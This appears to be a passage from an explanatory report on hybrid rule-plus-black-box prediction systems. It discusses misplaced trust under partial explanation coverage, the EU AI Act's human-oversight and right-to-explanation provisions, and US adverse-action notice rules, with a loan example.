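The worry about misplaced trust is reasonable, because a user who gets mostly correct labels with readable explanations may assume that the unexplained labels are just as accurate. In the review example, that user would expect 86% accuracy from the black box when it is actually 66%. A missing explanation could instead serve as a warning, making people check more carefully or even reject correct black-box labels.

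None of the hybrid studies discussed so far provides direct evidence on whether partial coverage supports trust or oversight. Pan and colleagues asked people to choose between a rule and a black box, and Swamy and colleagues asked teachers which explanations they preferred. Neither study measured whether explanations for some cases changed people's reliance on predictions for others. The radiology experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite measured reliance, with encouraging results, but its system could highlight the relevant parts of any x-ray, so it did not test partial coverage.

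An experiment could settle the question. Two groups would use the same hybrid, but only one would see explanations for the covered cases. Neither would see explanations for the deferred cases. If the first group accepted more of the black box's wrong labels, the explanations would have raised trust where it wasn't deserved. A third group could also see the error rate of the component that made each prediction, which would test a simple remedy.

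### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a specific rule on human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its text as of July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect unexpected behaviour
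- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore or reverse the output in a particular case
- intervene or stop the system.

Oversight is meant to address the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* lists risk management, accuracy and robustness among those requirements, so a readable rule list does not replace testing the black box.

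Article 14 sets no minimum share of decisions that people must be able to read. A hybrid could help with the first two items, because it can mark each deferred case and show the error rate of the component that decided it. The third is harder for deferred cases. The article directs providers to take account of "the interpretation tools and methods available", which leaves room for explanations produced after the fact. So 90% coverage doesn't by itself show whether a system complies.

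These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses include AI in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's timeline.

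Systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An owner who adds rules to an older hybrid or retrains its gate would therefore have to judge whether the change is significant.

### Explaining a decision to the person affected

A separate provision, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it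 or where the law makes an exception.

The right belongs to each affected person, so explaining 90% of decisions doesn't fulfil the duty to the other 10%. A black box may still be allowed, because the article refers to the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and doesn't expressly require an account of every step inside the model. If a person reviews a deferred case and reaches an independent decision, their reasons could be part of the explanation. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that an explanation must let people recognise a violation of their rights and challenge the decision, and that it should include the specific data used. A notice stating only that a neural network decided the case would not meet that standard.

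It is less clear whether the right has any practical effect yet. Under the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026. The text doesn't postpone Article 86, but it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends. The exemption for older systems also appears to cover their operators until the design changes significantly. These provisions suggest that few people can use the right before December 2027, though a court could read them differently.

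In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles anyone refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons, given in an adverse-action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty covers every refused applicant, so a lender using a hybrid would need another way to find accurate reasons for those the black box refused. A post-hoc explainer might supply these reasons, but the lender would have to make sure they are the factors the black box used.

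Both laws mainly concern unfavourable decisions, so overall coverage is the wrong figure to check. Suppose a hybrid handles 10,000 loan applications with 90% coverage.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 7,600 | 1,400 | 9,000 |
| Black box | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The rules explain 95% of the approvals but only 70% of the refusals, leaving 600 refused applicants without a readable reason. If the black box handles a larger share of one demographic group, that group may be overrepresented among the 600. Jabbar Zare and colleagues relate such gaps to research on recourse, which studies whether people in different groups have equally practical ways to overturn a bad decision. An applicant who doesn't know why the lender refused can't tell what to change.

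A lender could instead let the black box approve applications but not refuse them. The 600 applications it would have refused would go to loan officers, who would have to assess each one themselves, because if they only confirmed the black box's answer, the applicant would still get no reason for the refusal.
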